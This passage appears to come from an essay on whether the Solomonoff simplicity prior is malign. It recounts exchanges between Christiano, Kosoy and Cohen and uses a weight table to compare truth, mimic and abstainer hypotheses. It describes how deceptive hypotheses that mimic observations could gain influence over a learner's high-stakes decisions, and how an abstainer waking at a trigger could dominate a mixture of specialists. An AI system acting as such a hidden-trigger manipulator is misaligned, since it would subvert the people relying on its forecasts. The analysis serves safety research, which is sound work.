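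Christiano worried that a program could run every possible computation and let the free bridge rules select the one it needed. Kosoy answered that this selection would be very improbable. Selecting an n-bit program requires about n states of the random machine to have exactly the right transitions, which has a probability of about m^−n if the machine has m states. For a 100-bit program and a 1,000-state machine, that is about 2^−1,000, whereas the probability of drawing the program directly from the simplicity prior is about 2^−100.

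Christiano also feared that agents could exploit any error that remained in a simplicity prior. Bridge rules are only one source of error. Others are the choice of programming language and the failure to give extra weight to important decisions. Kosoy was more optimistic, because attackers who evolve in universes that a biased prior favours will tend to share its bias. They would then target other universes of that kind and compete less well with the truth in ours.

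Christiano preferred to make the learner as good at reasoning as the agents inside its hypotheses. If those agents gain an advantage by concentrating on important decisions, the learner should notice and also give more weight to the possibility that its decision is important. This resembles the promotion he and Cohen had discussed, except that the learner would have to discover the agents' improvements itself.

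Kosoy later developed a theory that eliminates bridge rules, and asked what a malign hypothesis could then explain about the laws of physics that the truth couldn't. Christiano accepted that this would remove one of the malign hypothesis's advantages, but not the one it gets from concentrating on important decisions. A learner that withholds its forecast when the honest hypothesis has too little weight can work only if that weight isn't negligible. Christiano roughly required the honest description to be at most 30 bits longer than the malign one, which would give it at least about a billionth of the malign one's weight.

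### Could an abstainer do the same?

Cohen's first premise doesn't apply to an abstainer, because it never has to compute the truth's forecasts before its trigger. It can therefore easily be shorter than the truth. But its weight stays fixed, so unlike a mimic's, its short description doesn't give it a large vote. The next table is for a hypothetical mixture in which the mimic is 100 bits shorter than the truth and the abstainer is far shorter than both.

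| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Prior weight | Weight after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,000 | 2^−1,000 | about 2^−100 |
| Mimic | 900 | 2^−900 | almost 1 |
| Abstainer | 200 | 2^−200 | 2^−200 |

The mimic overtakes every other hypothesis because it explains the data in fewer bits than the truth does. The abstainer explains none of the data, so to have half the vote at its trigger, it would need a prior weight of about one half, which corresponds to a one-bit description.

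The agents in the malign-prior argument can't avoid this limit by abstaining. If Xu's 16 bytes were enough to describe them, they would have a weight of 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39, and knowing more about our universe would not increase it. They gain influence only by reproducing our observations while rival hypotheses fail to. In Matolcsi's version, a simulation counts only if the oracle in it has the same memories as the real one, so a hypothesis that abstains on those memories gives the oracle no reason to think it is in a simulation.

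An abstainer can exploit decisions without feedback, as Christiano suggested the malign agents might. If it woke only for those decisions, it would never lose weight, however often it was wrong. But its vote would be tiny each time, so it would affect only forecasts with enormous stakes or very fine margins.

This limit assumes that other hypotheses with most of the mixture's weight are awake at the trigger. They needn't include the truth, or even predict well. In Solomonoff's mixture, the assumption holds because every hypothesis is full. In a mixture of specialists, an abstainer that wakes alone has the whole vote, even if its weight is only 2^−200. Adding one honest full hypothesis might barely reduce that share. If the full hypothesis had a weight of 2^−210 when the abstainer woke, and all the others were asleep, the abstainer would still have 99.9% of the vote.
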